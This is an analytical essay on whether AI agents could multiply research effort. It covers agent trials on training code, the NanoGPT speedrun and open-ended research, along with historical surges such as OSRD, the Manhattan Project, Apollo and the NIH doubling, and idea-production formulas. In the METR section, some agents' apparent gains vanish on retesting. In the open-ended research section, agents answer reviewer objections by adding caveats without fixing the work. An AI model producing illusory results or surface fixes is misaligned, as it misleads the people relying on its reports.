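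The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on the training code of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy said the gains were real but the work was not novel research. The mathematician Terence Tao says AI has helped solve about fifty of the open problems left by Paul Erdős, while around six hundred remain.

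If the model is right, 25-fold growth in the number of agents would add little to research on a problem once they have found all the improvements they can. Further progress would require more capable agents, and each new generation would bring another burst of it. If releases were frequent, these bursts could look like steady growth. But the ceiling applies to each problem separately, so a larger population of agents could still work through more of the many scientific problems that nobody has studied for long. The model leaves out the help agents give to people and, as Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge, the possibility that a human discovery brings new improvements within the agents' reach.

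### People and agents on the same problem

METR (2026) tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from 45 minutes to less than two. METR wanted to find each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement and below which the agent would achieve more.

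Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that another 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. An AI judge's estimates of the work behind each past contribution gave a similar figure. METR then ran agents six times, starting from the March 2026 record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* puts at about 1% and 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the project so far.

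The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, while the $2,500 for people covers only their labour. METR thinks a more economical set-up would cut costs considerably but would probably not raise the largest improvement the agents can find. However, developers may have trained their models on this contest, which would inflate the agents' results. METR did not test the models released during the summer, or people and agents working together.

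Agents look much better on work that nobody has optimised yet. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster, whereas a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, finds that current models do tasks at the limit of their time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. Agents can do tasks within their reach this cheaply and still improve a program by only 1% when experts have already been improving it for two years.

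### Two open research questions

All of these tests give the agent a score to raise, which much research lacks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research without such a score. It used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and further credit for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed what the agent wrote.

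The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Humans helped only with logistics, such as one software fault and a deadline extension. Nine of eleven members of the wider team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

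The agents began with hypotheses much like those of the original authors and gave them up after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. An AI reviewer that read their drafts raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. It did not recommend acceptance in any of its fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their running budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

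Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had answered the same questions in their own way. The standard was high, since NeurIPS rejects most papers written by people. Still, the reviewers were confident, and another agent running GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended research of this kind.

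Anthropic got a more favourable result when it asked agents to find a way for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. In another test, Anthropic asked its models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. Claude judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

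### What 3.1 agent-workdays might be worth

We can now convert OpenAI's running time into researcher-equivalents, though the inputs are guesses. Suppose first that an agent, when it succeeds, does as much in an hour as a person would. Three further assumptions are needed: how much of the running time yields work that somebody uses, how valuable that work is compared with an average hour of research, and how much human time it takes to supervise each agent-workday. Then

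researchers added per researcher = 3.1 × (success × value − supervision)

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success: running time that yields usable work | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Value, compared with average research (task mix) | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Supervision, in workdays per agent-workday | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Researchers added per researcher | 0 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

In the middle case, half of the 3.1 agent-workdays produce useful work, and that work is worth half as much as average research because agents do more coding and monitoring than planning. The agents therefore contribute as much as 0.78 of a researcher. Supervising them takes 0.31 of a workday, or about two and a half hours, so the net gain is just under 0.5 of a researcher. In the low case, supervision cancels out the agents' entire contribution. Researchers would probably notice this and use agents less, although METR's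 trial suggests they might not notice soon.

Kwa's formula gives similar numbers for Anthropic. His central estimate corresponds to 1.5 additional researchers per researcher, near the high case. Rush's assumptions correspond to 0.6, near the middle case. Both figures would be somewhat higher in researcher-equivalents because of duplication.

The assumption about speed matters as much as the other three. If agents work three times as fast as people and the rest of the middle case holds, they add 2 researchers per researcher instead of 0.5. If they work at a third of human speed, perhaps because they spend most of their time waiting for experiments, they add nothing. OpenAI has not said how much human work an hour of running time replaces. Without that number, its figure of 3.1 could mean anything from no gain to a tripling of its research effort.

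If AI added the equivalent of half a researcher for each of the 10,000 people at the frontier laboratories, it would be supplying 5,000 researcher-equivalents, or about 0.04% of the world's researchers. This excludes AI agents used by researchers elsewhere, so the true level is higher. Starting from 0.04% instead of the 1% in the earlier example would delay parity by about a year if AI research effort grows 25-fold each year, and by almost five years if it doubles each year.

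## What past surges in research effort looked like

Worldwide research effort has grown slowly for as long as anyone has measured it, but governments have sometimes multiplied the effort in a single field within a few years. These surges are the closest historical parallels to a sudden supply of AI labour. How close the parallel is depends on how much research the field had at the start and where the extra researchers came from, since moving a physicist from one problem to another doesn't increase total research effort.

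### American research in the Second World War

Before World War II, the US government paid for little research outside agriculture. In June 1940 President Roosevelt approved a committee to organise civilian scientists for war. A year later he expanded it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), under the engineer Vannevar Bush. Its budget rose 23-fold in two years, from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $39.6 million in 1941–42 and $142.5 million in 1942–43 (Gross and Sampat, 2022, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*).

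Growth then nearly stopped. OSRD spent about $536 million in all, which leaves $348 million for its last three fiscal years. Even if it had spent all of that in the two years before the war ended, the yearly average would have been only about a fifth higher than in 1942–43.

The budget also grew far faster than the number of leading scientists on the work. By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, OSRD research had already involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists. Recruiting every remaining top physicist would have raised the number involved by only 28%. Later growth must have come from scientists giving more of their time, and from engineers, students, technicians and equipment.

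Nearly all of these people had been doing other work. OSRD looked for contractors that already had the staff and laboratories, and asked companies to take their best researchers off their own projects. Patents show how far the work shifted. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) reports that radar made up 6.6% of patents from OSRD research, compared with 0.2% of all American patents from 1933 to 1940. The armed forces also took at least 15,000 scientists into uniform, where many of them probably did little research.

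Radar had the largest programme. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began in November 1940 with about 20 scientists and grew to nearly 4,000 people, roughly 200 times as many. It was testing radar sets from the roof within three months and eventually worked on more than 100 systems. MIT claimed in 1946 that five years of work had advanced the field by 25 years. If so, radar progressed about five times as fast as it otherwise would have, but MIT was judging its own laboratory. Radar research as a whole grew less than 200-fold, because the Army, the Navy and a private laboratory had worked on radar before the war. The laboratory also began with a British invention, the cavity magnetron, which made short-wave radar practical. Without it, the added researchers would probably have achieved much less.

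The extra effort on penicillin produced uneven results. Nine firms, two universities and a government department failed to find a way to synthesise the drug, although some scientists had promised results within months. The programme did succeed in growing it from mould, which was mainly a production problem. Output rose from 40 million units a month in 1942, enough for about 40 patients, to nearly 650 billion in June 1945, enough for about 650,000.

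How much OSRD added to American research as a whole is less clear. Gross and Sampat say that it spent ten to a hundred times what the government had previously invested in research. But NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs*, a summary of their work, says only that it more than doubled the government's earlier outlays. Bush's own report of 1945, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, fits the lower figure. It put federal research spending in 1940 at $69 million, and OSRD averaged about $90 million a year. Bush's figures for industry and universities bring the national total for 1940 to about $340 million, so OSRD's budget for 1942–43 was less than half of what the country was already spending. (The military's own research and the atomic bomb came on top of this.)

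Federal research spending stayed high after the war. It reached $625 million in the year before September 1947, according to a presidential statement from that month in the Truman Library (1947). Adjusted for inflation, that was about six times the 1940 level. According to another statement in the Truman Library from two weeks later, the basic limit on the nation's scientific progress was a shortage of highly trained scientists. The war had made this shortage worse. Bush estimated that it had kept about 150,000 students from taking a first degree in science or technology.

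### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which people usually have in mind when they call for a great research effort, employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944, less than two years after it began. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts the total who worked on it before the end of the war at about 485,000, much higher than the peak because so many left and had to be replaced.

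Very few Manhattan Project workers did research. Most built or operated the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced uranium and plutonium. The construction camp at Hanford alone housed 50,000 people, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Physicists designed the bomb at Los Alamos, which together with its related sites had a couple of thousand employees at most and barely shows on Wellerstein's chart.

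Wellerstein doesn't give a number for the scientists, but we can roughly estimate it from spending. *Atomic Audit* (1998), edited by Stephen Schwartz, puts the project's cost through 1945 at $1.9 billion, including $74 million for Los Alamos and $70 million for other research and development. Research was therefore less than 8% of the cost. The same share of the peak workforce would be about 9,500 people, including technicians and clerks.

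Spending on fission research still grew roughly a hundredfold. It cost a few hundred thousand dollars in 1941, before the all-out effort, while the $144 million averages out to $36 million a year from 1942 to 1945. Scientists in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942, and the project tested a bomb in July 1945. Nobody knows how long this would have taken at the old level of effort, so we can't tell how much the increase sped it up.

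Research alone would not have produced an atomic bomb in time. The Chicago reactor would have had to run for 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. The government was also willing to pay for several approaches at once. In May 1942 five methods of making bomb material looked equally promising, so the scientists in charge proposed building pilot plants for all of them. The Manhattan Project abandoned two the next year. Working on the methods in parallel duplicated work but saved time, which made sense when the project's leaders feared that Germany might build a bomb first.

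### The long-run effects of wartime contracts

Gross and Sampat (2023) examined whether the surge had lasting effects. They collected records of all 2,254 OSRD contracts and the resulting patents, and linked them to American patents from 1930 to 1970. They grouped patents into clusters, each covering one technology in one county, such as communications in the county containing Cambridge, Massachusetts. They calculated the share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 that came from OSRD funding, then compared clusters with higher and lower shares over time.

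Before 1940, patenting followed the same trend in clusters where the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) would be most active as in other clusters. During the war it surged in the clusters with the most OSRD activity, then fell when the contracts ended and grew rapidly again in the 1950s. Doubling a cluster's OSRD share was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. In the county around Cambridge, Massachusetts, communications patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war, fell back to about their prewar level, and by 1965 were more than ten times that level.

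The later growth came mainly from new firms that started in the same places and others that moved in, apparently because they gained from being near each other. Less of it came from the firms and inventors who had held wartime contracts, or from patents that built directly on their inventions. If this is right, a temporary surge in research can start growth that continues for decades after the surge ends. Forecasts that count only the output of the added researchers would miss this effect.

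A comparison between clusters may not show whether the country as a whole invented more. If engineers moved from Ohio to Massachusetts, patents would fall in Ohio and rise in Massachusetts, and the study would find a large difference even if the national total had not grown. Gross and Sampat acknowledge that their method identifies widening gaps between places. They therefore also compare American with foreign patenting, and find that the United States pulled ahead after the war in the fields that OSRD had funded. This makes a national gain more likely, although Britain and France had come out of the war much poorer, which may account for part of the gap.

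OSRD may also have picked technologies that were about to flourish anyway. Gross and Sampat reply that it chose projects for their military value, and the matching trends before 1940 support them. But radar and electronics may have been both militarily urgent and ready for commercial growth, which pre-war trends would not show.

### Apollo

NASA's spending rose 15-fold, from about $0.4 billion in 1960 to $5.9 billion in 1966. Its workforce grew almost ninefold, from about 47,000 people in 1960 to 411,000 in 1965. More than 90% of the 411,000 worked for contractors, and many of them were factory workers, technicians and clerks.

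According to a National Academies report from the early 1960s, the United States already had about 950,000 engineers and 500,000 scientists. Aircraft and missile companies could move their staff to space contracts. Some of the younger people were newly trained, but most must have come from other jobs, as in the war.

When demand for scientists rises faster than their number, some of the extra spending goes to higher pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee found that federal research spending raised the wages of scientists and engineers, especially physicists and aeronautical engineers. He concluded that ignoring the rise in wages could make research policy look 30 to 50% more effective than it is. A 15-fold rise in NASA's spending therefore represents a smaller rise in research effort.

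Apollo achieved its goal in July 1969, when two astronauts landed on the Moon. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) studied whether the programme also helped the economy, using data on American manufacturing from 1947 to 1992. It focused on places whose inventors had already worked on the kinds of technology in which the Soviet programme was strong, because these places received a windfall when the US government decided to catch up. Simply comparing places with and without NASA contracts could have been misleading, since NASA may have chosen places that were going to prosper anyway.

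In industries related to space, NASA-funded research raised output, employment and investment. Workers moved to the places that benefited, so some local gains could have come at the expense of other places, but Kantor and Whalley found that this migration did not make the local effects differ from the national ones. They nevertheless conclude that the space programme had only modest economic effects, which their working paper (2023) had called "meaningful". In a Florida State University summary (2026), Kantor describes the economic results as far more targeted than people often assume.

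This does not show that a 15-fold rise in spending yielded little research. NASA wanted to reach the Moon, and much of what its engineers learned was of little use to a car factory. The effect is also hard to separate from everything else that changed after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. *Astronomy* describes how American schools shifted their science teaching in those years from the workings of household appliances towards experiments and data analysis. That would have produced more scientists later even without Apollo.

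The surge was also brief. By 1970, NASA's spending had fallen by more than a third, and federal funding of industrial research fell by about a tenth in the early 1970s.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, had a budget of $13.6 billion in 1998. Congress doubled it to $27.1 billion by 2003. Research costs rose too, so the real increase was closer to two thirds.

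Unlike OSRD, the NIH mostly paid for research that scientists themselves proposed, so the effect can be seen in its grants. The approximate numbers below come from NIH records and cover research project grants, the main type.

| Year | Applications | New awards | Share of applications funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 24,000 | 7,500 | 31% |
| 2003 | 35,000 | 10,400 | 30% |
| 2006 | 46,000 | 9,100 | 20% |

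The budget doubled, but the number of new awards rose by less than 40%, partly because the average grant became larger. Applications kept rising after the budget stopped growing. Universities had built laboratories and taken on doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers during the boom, and by the time these researchers were ready to apply for their own grants, the budget was losing value to inflation.

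Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen, in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), blame the sudden slowdown for a career crisis among younger researchers. By then, scientists with a doctorate won their first major NIH grant at about 42 on average, up from about 36 in 1980. Most of that rise came before the doubling, so the extra money did not cause it, but did not reverse it either.

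The doubling's effect on medicine is much harder to determine, because the Human Genome Project finished in the same period, computers and laboratory instruments improved greatly, and drug companies spent heavily on their own research. A discovery can also take decades to become a treatment. The episode is better evidence of how a research system absorbs money than of how much knowledge the money buys. Even a doubling over five years, which is slow compared with the forecasts for AI, left a mismatch between the number of researchers and the number of grants for years.

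### China since the 1990s

China expanded research by training new people. Its number of full-time-equivalent researchers tripled from about 520,000 in 1995 to 1.59 million in 2008, growing about 9% a year. China then adopted a stricter international definition, which cut the count to 1.15 million in 2009. By 2020 the count had doubled to 2.3 million, growing about 6% a year.

Universities made this possible by expanding admissions from 1.1 million students in 1998 to 6.1 million in 2008. The expansion was a deliberate policy, and the country could afford it because its economy was growing by about 10% a year. Research spending rose from 0.6% of national output in the mid-1990s to more than 2.5% in the early 2020s, even as output grew rapidly.

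By the late 2010s China was publishing more scientific papers than the United States, and the number of Chinese patents had grown even faster. Both counts overstate the growth in useful results, because universities paid researchers for publishing in foreign journals and local governments paid firms to file patents. China could also learn from research already done elsewhere, and many of its scientists had studied abroad. We therefore can't infer from its fast technological progress how much tripling the number of researchers speeds up discoveries that are new to the world.

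### What happens when researchers arrive from outside

In all these cases, governments expanded research for a reason, and that reason may also have affected the results. Sudden migrations are closer to an experiment, because political events outside science determine who arrives and when.

Soviet mathematicians had worked in relative isolation and were particularly strong in areas such as partial differential equations, while Americans did more in statistics and operations research. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated. NBER's 2012 summary of the research reports that about 30% settled in the United States, which is roughly 300 people. Their arrival sharply increased the number of experts in some subjects and hardly changed it in others.

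*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) compares two groups of American mathematicians before and after 1992: those whose earlier work overlapped most with Soviet specialities, and those whose work overlapped little. The first group became less productive, more likely to move to less prestigious institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write a paper of outstanding influence. The émigrés' own papers made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they greatly increased the total output of American mathematics.

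Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger studied an earlier migration in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014). In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists from German universities, and some of the dismissed chemists moved to the United States. Moser and her colleagues compared American inventors' patents from 1920 to 1970 in the émigrés' research fields with those in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patenting rose 31% more in the émigrés' fields.

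The émigrés might have chosen fields that were already about to grow in America. Moser and her colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, whether or not those chemists later went to the United States. They again found a substantial increase.

These results are compatible because the studies measure different things. Borjas and Doran followed mathematicians who were already in America. Moser and her colleagues counted the patents of all American inventors in a field, including those who entered it after the émigrés arrived. When they looked at individual inventors, they found that the increase came from these newcomers rather than from established inventors becoming more productive. Neither study found that the arrivals benefited researchers already in the field.

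The remaining difference probably has more to do with how much room each field had for new researchers. The American mathematicians and the émigrés were competing for a limited number of university posts and for space in the same journals. Chemists could also work in industry, which was expanding and could hire anyone the émigrés trained, and there was no fixed number of patents.

Both measures are biased. If journals publish about the same number of papers every year, the total can't rise much even when mathematicians prove more or better theorems, so Borjas and Doran may have missed some of the gain. The 31% figure probably overstates the gain to American chemistry as a whole, because some inventors who entered the émigrés' fields would otherwise have patented inventions in other fields, and the figure doesn't subtract those lost patents. The patent study also covers its fields for up to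 37 years, long enough for the émigrés' students to have careers of their own.

Both migrations were small, and the newcomers were unusually accomplished people who brought knowledge that few Americans had. Adding ordinary researchers with the same training as those already in the field might achieve less.

### How large the surges were

The table gives the size of each episode. Dollar figures are not adjusted for inflation.

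| Episode | Measure | Start | Peak or end | Increase | Growth per year | Where people came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSRD, 1940–41 to 1942–43 | Budget | $6.2 million | $142.5 million | 23-fold in 2 years | 4.8-fold | Other research, mostly |
| MIT radar laboratory, from 1940 | Staff | about 20 | nearly 4,000 | 200-fold in under 5 years | about 3-fold | Other research, industry and universities |
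| Fission research, 1941 to 1942–45 | Yearly spending | a few hundred thousand dollars | about $36 million | roughly 100-fold in about 3 years | about 5-fold | Other research, mostly |
| Manhattan Project, 1942–44 | All employees | very few | 125,310 | not meaningful | not meaningful | Construction and industry, mostly |
| NASA, 1960–66 | Spending | $0.4 billion | $5.9 billion | 15-fold in 6 years | 57% | See next row |
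| NASA and contractors, 1960–65 | All employees | 47,000 | 411,000 | 9-fold in 5 years | 54% | Other industries, some new graduates |
| NIH, 1998–2003 | Budget | $13.6 billion | $27.1 billion | 2-fold in 5 years | 15% | Existing laboratories, new trainees |
| American industrial laboratories, 1940–50 | All employees | 72,000 | 175,000 | 2.4-fold in 10 years | 9% | Other work and new graduates |
| China, 1995–2008 | Researchers | 520,000 | 1.59 million | 3-fold in 13 years | 9% | New graduates, mostly |

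(The 1950 figure for industrial laboratories comes from a history of American engineering published by the National Academies.)

The fastest rises started with very few researchers. A laboratory of 20 people can become 200 times as large by hiring fewer than 4,000, and a country with tens of thousands of scientists can move that many from other work. China had to add more than a million researchers to triple its total. It could not take them from elsewhere, so the increase took 13 years.

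Radar and fission are the only single, well-defined fields in which research effort rose roughly a hundredfold or more. They are poor guides to ordinary research because both fields were young, each had a recent discovery to exploit, and the government cared little about cost. NASA increased effort in space technology perhaps tenfold, though much of that effort was manufacturing.

National totals grew much more slowly, even when governments were trying hardest. According to the National Academies, the proportion of American workers who were scientists or engineers doubled between 1940 and 1960, a period that includes the Second World War, the postwar expansion of universities and the start of the space race. The labour force grew by about a quarter, so the number of scientists and engineers rose roughly 2.5-fold in twenty years, or just under 5% a year.

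None of these episodes multiplied the world's research effort within a few years. The wartime programmes mainly changed what existing researchers worked on, while Apollo and the NIH expansion each involved only part of one country's research. China had the largest effect on the number of researchers. The *UNESCO Science Report 2010* puts the number in China at 0.81 million in 2002 and 1.42 million in 2007. This increase of 12% a year accounted for over two fifths of the worldwide increase. The number of researchers grew by 3.0% a year in the rest of the world and by 4.4% a year worldwide, so China raised the global growth rate by about 1.4 percentage points.

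## Extending the historical link between researchers and progress

Nobody has seen what a sudden, manyfold rise in research effort would do to technology as a whole, so forecasters take a formula that fits decades of slow growth and extend it to growth many times faster. Their results depend heavily on how the formula behaves at levels of effort far above today's.

### The formula

MacAskill and Moorhouse use an idea production function that is standard in growth economics:

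growth rate of *A* = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, measured by total factor productivity, and *S* is research effort, the effective number of researchers. The constant α sets the scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) represents the duplication penalty. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse set it at 0.75, so a doubling raises the rate by 68% and a hundredfold increase raises it about 32-fold.

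The exponent β (beta) represents the rising difficulty of ideas. It is set at 2.4, so after technology doubles, the same research effort improves it only a fifth as fast in percentage terms. Because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, restoring the old pace takes about nine times as many of them.

If research effort grows at a steady rate for long enough, technology also settles into steady growth:

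growth rate of *A* = λ × growth rate of *S* ÷ β

With research effort growing 4% a year, this gives 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year, which MacAskill and Moorhouse treat as the normal rate of progress.

### A century in a decade

At 1.25% a year, technology improves about 3.5-fold in a century. Achieving that in ten years requires ten times the normal rate of improvement, which takes 10^(1 ÷ 0.75), or 21.5, times as much research effort immediately. The difficulty of finding new ideas then also rises ten times as fast as usual, so effort must keep growing at 40% a year instead of 4%. Ten years of 40% growth is a 29-fold rise, so the total increase in research effort is 21.5 × 29, or about 620-fold.

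This total is a little low because of how it compounds growth. At 4% a year, research effort rises 50-fold in a normal century, and a decade with the same amount of progress needs the same rise. Multiplying that by 21.5 gives nearly 1,100. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a rounder figure of 1,000 in their conclusion.

A 21.5-fold increase in AI research effort would happen gradually. The table shows the formula's exact solution when effort grows at a constant rate from the start.

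| Growth of research effort per year | Total rise in ten years | Years of normal progress in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.5-fold | 10 |
| 2-fold | 1,000-fold | 80 |
| 3-fold | 59,000-fold | 160 |
| 5-fold | 10 million-fold | 280 |
| 25-fold | 100 trillion-fold | 660 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario for the decade after parity is fivefold growth. They calculate that technology would improve about 50-fold, equivalent to more than 300 years of normal progress. The exact solution is a 33-fold improvement, or 280 years of progress, but the difference doesn't affect their argument.

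The conclusion is fairly safe from errors in the growth rate of AI effort, provided that the formula still holds when effort is thousands or millions of times greater than today. If effort tripled each year, it would end the decade at less than a hundredth of the level it would reach with fivefold growth, but the formula would still give well over a century of progress. Even if effort only doubled each year, progress would be eight times as fast as normal.

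### Two curves with the same slope

The formula assumes that each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same percentage. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an alternative in which the rate of progress rises with the logarithm of effort, so each doubling adds a fixed amount to that rate. They suggest this might happen because a growing population of AI researchers would first do the work that is easiest to divide, until almost all that remained was waiting for experiments that have to run one after another.

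We can give both curves the same slope today, so that 1% more effort brings 0.75% faster progress on either. If research effort is *m* times today's, progress is *m*^0.75 times as fast as today on the power-law curve and (1 + 0.75 × ln *m*) times as fast on the logarithmic curve.

| Research effort, compared with today | Rate of progress, power law | Rate of progress, logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | 1.030 times | 1.029 times |
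| 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| 20 times | 9.5 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 180 times | 6.2 times |
| 10 million times | 180,000 times | 13 times |

The two are nearly identical after one normal year of growth. They differ by a factor of three at 20 times the research effort, and by a factor of more than 13,000 at ten million times.

Neither the table nor MacAskill and Moorhouse's logarithmic version accounts for ideas getting harder to find. In the logarithmic version, they find that a ten-million-fold rise in research effort would bring productivity growth to 19.6% a year. This is only somewhat above the 15% needed for a century of progress in a decade, which is ten times the starting rate of 1.5% in this calculation. They concede that the case for such a speed-up "no longer seems clear", especially once ideas also get harder to find.

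Adding the difficulty back in makes a large difference. With β at 2.4 and effort growing fivefold a year, the logarithm gives about 38 years of normal progress in ten years, while the power law gives 280. Under the logarithm, technology would still advance nearly four times as fast as normal, but the decade's progress would fall well short of a century's worth.

### Why steady growth fits both

Suppose, as in an example from the blog Slate Star Codex, that psychology began with ten people who made ten revolutionary discoveries in a generation. There are now about a hundred thousand experimental psychologists, and nobody expects a hundred thousand such discoveries from them. Perhaps the founders made the easy discoveries, or perhaps a hundred thousand people get in each other's way. Past growth cannot settle which explanation is right, because the number of discoveries would be disappointing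 in either case.

The same problem affects the exponents in the formula. When effort grows steadily, the growth rate of technology depends only on the ratio of λ to β, so any pair with the same ratio fits equally well. The more severe the duplication (a lower λ), the more slowly difficulty must be rising (a lower β). Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 3.1 assuming λ is 1, and at 2.4 assuming λ is 0.75. MacAskill and Moorhouse took the 0.75 figure from Bloom and colleagues, and the only other support they cite for it is some evidence that λ is above 0.5.

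Under the power law, this uncertainty matters less than one might expect. The table adjusts β so that each pair of exponents gives the same normal growth of 1.25% a year.

| λ | β | Effort needed at once for tenfold progress | Years of progress in ten, if effort grows 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 times | 310 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 21.5 times | 280 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 100 times | 220 |

The forecasts for the decade are close together because the pairs of parameter values that assume more duplicated research also assume that ideas get harder to find more slowly. A bigger problem is that λ might be 0.75 at today's level of research effort but much lower at a thousand times that level.

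To compare the two shapes with the past, we start both curves in the 1930s, because the logarithm above, which has a slope of 0.75 today, gives no progress when effort is below about a quarter of today's level. Suppose both curves had a slope of 0.75 in the 1930s instead. Effort rose about 20-fold over the next 70 years, which by itself would have made progress 9.5 times faster on the power law and 3.2 times faster on the logarithm. Progress did not speed up, so rising difficulty must have cancelled the whole gain. If productivity grew by an average of 1.5% a year, or 2.8-fold over the period, β must be about 2.2 for the power law and 1.1 for the logarithm.

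With these values, the power law gives steady productivity growth of 1.5% a year. With the logarithm, growth starts at 1.3% a year, rises to about 1.6% after 25 years and returns to 1.3% by the end of the period. Actual productivity growth has varied much more than this between decades, so nobody could use it to choose between the two functions. But if research effort now grew fivefold a year, this version of the logarithm would give only about 24 years of progress in ten years.

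Separating the effect of duplicated work from the effect of ideas getting harder to find would require a large change in research effort, made so quickly that technology hardly advanced in the meantime. The wartime programmes came closest, but nobody knows how fast radar or fission research would have advanced without the extra people. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reviews methods for estimating these exponents and finds that, for the economy as a whole, even the statistical evidence that measured research input affects total factor productivity is "remarkably weak".

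### How fast ideas get harder to find

Estimates of β also vary widely. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) lists values from earlier studies that correspond to a β between about 0.1 and 20 when λ is 1. If β were 20 and research effort grew fivefold each year, productivity growth would eventually rise only to about 8% a year. This is roughly six times the normal rate and, again, less than a century's worth of progress in a decade. The lowest value, from a study of people expelled to Germany after the Second World War, would make the results far more explosive than MacAskill and Moorhouse's.

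Some recent work disputes that ideas are getting harder to find. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) presents a study of patenting by all American firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input have risen on average, and firms whose patenting grows still become more productive, a relationship that has been fairly steady. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since a firm can split one invention into several patents. But *The Rising Returns to R&D*, a US Census Bureau working paper, measures productivity directly in manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and finds that the returns to research rose sharply.

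The Census paper suggests that productivity has stagnated even though research has become more effective, because competing firms make each other's results obsolete sooner. If this is right, the β in MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula partly measures rivalry. That would not necessarily justify a more optimistic AI forecast, because if two drug companies each ran a million AI researchers, much of what each gained could still come at the other's expense.

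A rival theory of growth does not assume that research gets harder as technology advances. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes models in which a constant research effort keeps a product improving at a constant percentage rate. When the number of researchers grows, so does the number of products, so the effort on each one stays the same and growth does not speed up. These models fit the combination of growing research and constant growth as well as the standard formula does. In their simplest form, they would also predict a larger effect from AI if the extra researchers worked on existing products rather than new ones. However, the evidence on single technologies counts against them. Research on computer chips rose 18-fold while chips kept improving at the same percentage rate.

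### Weaker recruits

Ekerdt and Wu accept that the productivity of research has fallen but attribute much of the fall to a decline in researchers' average ability. Between 1960 and 2017, the number of researchers in the United States rose sixfold, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. If the people best suited to research were already doing it in 1960, employers must have filled many of the new posts with less able people.

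Nobody has tested the ability of researchers since 1960, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from pay. They compare people who moved into or out of research between 2013 and 2015 with those who stayed. The movers earned about 6% less than other researchers, which suggests that people on the margin of a research career are less able than the average researcher. Changing jobs does not seem to explain the gap, because the movers earned more than their colleagues in other graduate work. Ekerdt and Wu estimate from these figures and the growing spread of salaries that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49%. Most of the fall came from the expansion of college education.

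Salaries are a rough measure of research ability, since a brilliant mathematician may earn less than an ordinary software engineer. But Ekerdt and Wu also cite a Danish study in which the average IQ of doctoral students fell substantially when the government added places.

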